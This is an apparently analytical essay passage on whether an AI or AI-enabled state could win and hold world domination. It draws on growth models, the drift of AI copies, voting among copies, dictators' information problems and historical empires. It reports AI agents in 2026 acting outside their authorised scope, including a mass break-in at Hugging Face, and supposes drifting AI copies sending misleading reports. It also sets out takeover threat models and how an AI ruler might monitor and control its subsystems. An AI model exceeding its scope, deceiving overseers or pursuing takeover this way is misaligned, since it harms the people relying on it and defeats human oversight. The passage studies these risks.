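If AI made technological progress much faster, a lead of a few months might be enough for world domination. Kokotajlo (2019) argued this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, in response to people who expected close rivals and coalitions to restrain any front-runner. He thought a 30-year technological lead had been enough during and after the Industrial Revolution, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough if progress became 10 to 100 times faster.

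He later found a mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Faster progress also shortens the lead. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers 100 a year. The leader is three years ahead, a tenth of the 30 years it needs. If AI then lets the rival discover 1,000 ideas a year, the leader needs to be only three years ahead, but its 300 ideas now put it less than four months ahead, which is still a tenth of what it needs.

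The leader therefore has to make many discoveries itself and keep them secret. Kokotajlo thought a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of such a period would probably gain a decisive lead. That figure is a guess, but his correction is sound, and it means faster progress alone doesn't make a short lead decisive.

A leader might instead outgrow everyone else. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies advanced AI, considers economies that can turn output into more AI workers, who then produce more output. Bigger economies would grow faster, and each would follow

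Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its starting output and k sets the speed of the feedback. With k at 0.0005, an economy of 60 starts by growing at 3 per cent a year and one of 40 at 2 per cent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |

The larger economy needs more than half of world output at the start, because otherwise the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it has more than half. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar increase in relative size would give the United States about 70 per cent.

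The objection that Forethought finds most convincing is that rivals would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so foreign firms would build many of the new machines. Rivals could take those machines apart and train their own models on the answers of any AI they could buy. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying, and that this effort would reduce the country's own income in the meantime. A small group that had seized the government might be more willing to accept that loss.

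A reader replied in a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that leaks would become much rarer once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets. That is a good answer to the kind of spying that helped end the American nuclear monopoly, but rivals could still copy from products, so the leader would still have to give up many foreign sales to prevent copying.

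### Goal drift and shared faults

An AI that ruled widely would have to run many copies or subsystems, and each would learn from different experience. If their goals drifted as they learned, they could come to disagree with the ruler and with one another. The ruler would then face the same principal-agent problem that human rulers face, even if none of its agents were greedy or ambitious. For example, a copy that had spent ten years running a port might start to treat the port's traffic as an end in itself. It could then send misleading reports to protect the port, or make decisions that the original would have rejected.

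Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting copies and also watching them for signs of drift. One sign is that a copy favours something that less-informed versions of itself strongly oppose. Another is that it can't settle a disagreement with copies that have had different experiences.

But a reset removes useful learning along with the drift. A port manager that lost its memory every month would never learn which pilots were reliable. The ruler could keep the facts in written records, but reading them might make a fresh copy drift in the same way. Extra checks also use computing power, and each new layer is likely to catch fewer errors than the last, as Tainter would expect.

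Voting among copies of the AI, like keeping several copies of stored data, protects only against independent errors, so Finnveden and colleagues propose it only for drift that is effectively random. In the table, each copy of the AI makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The last column adds a fault that misleads every copy at once in 1 per cent of decisions.

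| Number of copies voting | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 21 | About 1 in 740,000 | 1.0% |

Going from 5 copies to 21 almost eliminates the independent errors, but even a million copies could not bring the total below 1 per cent.

Identical copies of an AI are likely to share faults because they have the same design and training. If a false report fools one, it will probably fool the rest, and an attacker who finds a way to take over one can use the same method on the rest. Human officials are less reliable individually, but their faults vary more. When An Lushan rebelled, other Tang generals had different interests and fought him. If an AI general had concluded from the evidence that it should revolt, identical generals with the same evidence might have joined it.

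A ruler could reduce this danger by using systems with different designs and training. But systems different enough to catch one another's mistakes may also have different goals, so the ruler would have to make sure each kind was loyal. It could try to vary how the systems reason while keeping their goals the same. Nobody has shown whether this is possible for systems capable of governing.

Some evidence about present systems comes from accidents. In 2026, AI developers reported that their own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had acted outside their authorised scope. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being tested on their hacking skills. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the AI model GLM-5.2 in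 its defence, so the spread of AI also helped the target.

These incidents show that software agents can exceed their orders even though they have no careers or families to advance, and that many can do so together. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because the public hears mainly about failures that developers notice. They also don't establish how later systems will behave, since better training may make such conduct rare, while greater skill may make it harder to detect. The incidents suggest that developers had not solved alignment by 2026, but they don't show that developers never will.

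### What a ruler can't easily learn

People who fear a ruler tell him what they think is safe to say. During China's Great Leap Forward in 1958, local officials competed to report record harvests, and the government announced a harvest of about 375 million tonnes of grain, when the real figure was nearer 200 million. The state took grain based on these reports, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions. Repression also hides how much support a ruler has, as Kuran pointed out. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma.

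*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, models a dictator whose repression makes him safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses subordinates more for loyalty and less for competence, which makes a serious mistake more likely. An AI ruler could avoid this tradeoff if its agents were reliably aligned, but would face it too if it couldn't verify their loyalty.

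AI could also make a human dictator's information worse. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) disputes the common view that AI simply strengthens autocrats, arguing that it can undermine their regimes "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). A government that trains AI on what its officials record and its subjects dare to say will get its own assumptions back. Democracies use biased systems too, but people who notice the bias can protest and have some chance of getting it corrected, whereas in an autocracy the bias may stay hidden from the people at the top.

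Suppose two districts each have 1,000 secret opponents of the regime. The ruler suspects the north, so he sends 80 of his 100 police officers there and the other 20 to the south. Each officer arrests one opponent, so the north then has 80 arrests and the south 20. A system that treats arrests as a measure of disloyalty will recommend moving more officers north, which will produce more arrests there.

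A more capable system would notice that arrests per officer are the same in both districts, so greater intelligence would help with this error. It would help less if everyone in both districts praised the ruler, because that praise would contain little information. The ruler could look for indirect evidence, such as who tries to emigrate, or have AI systems listen to private conversations. People would then have reason to disguise this evidence too, perhaps with help from their own AI. Even a perfect record of what people think today might not reveal whether they would join a revolt once it looked likely to succeed.

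A human ruler may also prefer an adviser that agrees with him. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a Stanford study in which participants rated flattering and non-flattering AI systems as equally objective. The cognitive scientist Marcus's *sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt* discusses a Princeton study that found flattering AI could keep people from discovering good ideas. Neither study tested rulers, who may be more suspicious than most people. Developers could also train an adviser to be candid, so this problem depends more on the ruler's preferences than on AI's abilities.

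The economist Friedrich Hayek's argument would apply even if everyone were honest. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he wrote that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who know a particular place and moment. One person knows that a machine is idle, and another that a ship is leaving half empty. A central planner can't gather all this in time to use it. Prices make much of the gathering unnecessary. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users buy less, although most never learn why.

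AI could remove a large part of this difficulty. Copies that ran the factories and ships could report what they knew almost instantly, and a planner with enough computing power could use more reports than a ministry could handle. An AI ruler could also allow markets and watch the prices. But if it left decisions to local copies because they knew more, those copies would be acting on different experience, which creates the danger of drift.

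Greater intelligence helps a ruler least when the knowledge it needs doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows whether a new product or way of organising a town will work until someone tries it, so a ruler who banned experiments to keep society stable would also lose the knowledge they produce. An institution that stopped progress would be poorer and make more mistakes, but with no rivals left, those mistakes might not end its rule. The information problem is therefore a stronger argument against an AI ruler that still has competitors than against one that already controls the world.

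### No world empire to compare

No state has ever ruled the whole world. The British Empire, the largest by area, covered about a quarter of the world's land after the First World War, and the Mongol Empire covered less than a fifth. Every empire had outsiders who could invade it, shelter its exiles or show its subjects another way to live.

This makes past lifespans a poor guide to how long a world government would last. Ciliberti's annual risk of about 1 in 298 includes the risk of conquest, which such a government would not face. Subtracting conquests wouldn't give a reliable estimate, because foreign rivals also affect the other risks. Rivals make armies expensive and give rebels allies, but fear of invasion can unite an elite and keep generals loyal.

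Outsiders have also rescued states and taught them. The Tang recovered their capitals with Uyghur help, and China grew rich after 1978 partly by adopting foreign methods. A world government would have no outsiders to rescue or teach it. Any serious mistake it made would affect the whole world at once, and no other state would be left to show that a different policy worked better.

The closest comparisons are states that had little to fear from their neighbours for a time, and their outcomes differed. The Inca Empire had no rival of comparable size in the 1520s, yet two half-brothers fought a civil war over the throne after the ruler died. Japan's shoguns tightly restricted foreign contact from the 1630s and kept the country largely at peace for more than two centuries. Neither state was completely isolated. A Spanish force captured the winner of the Inca war in 1532, and an American squadron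 sailed into Edo Bay in 1853.
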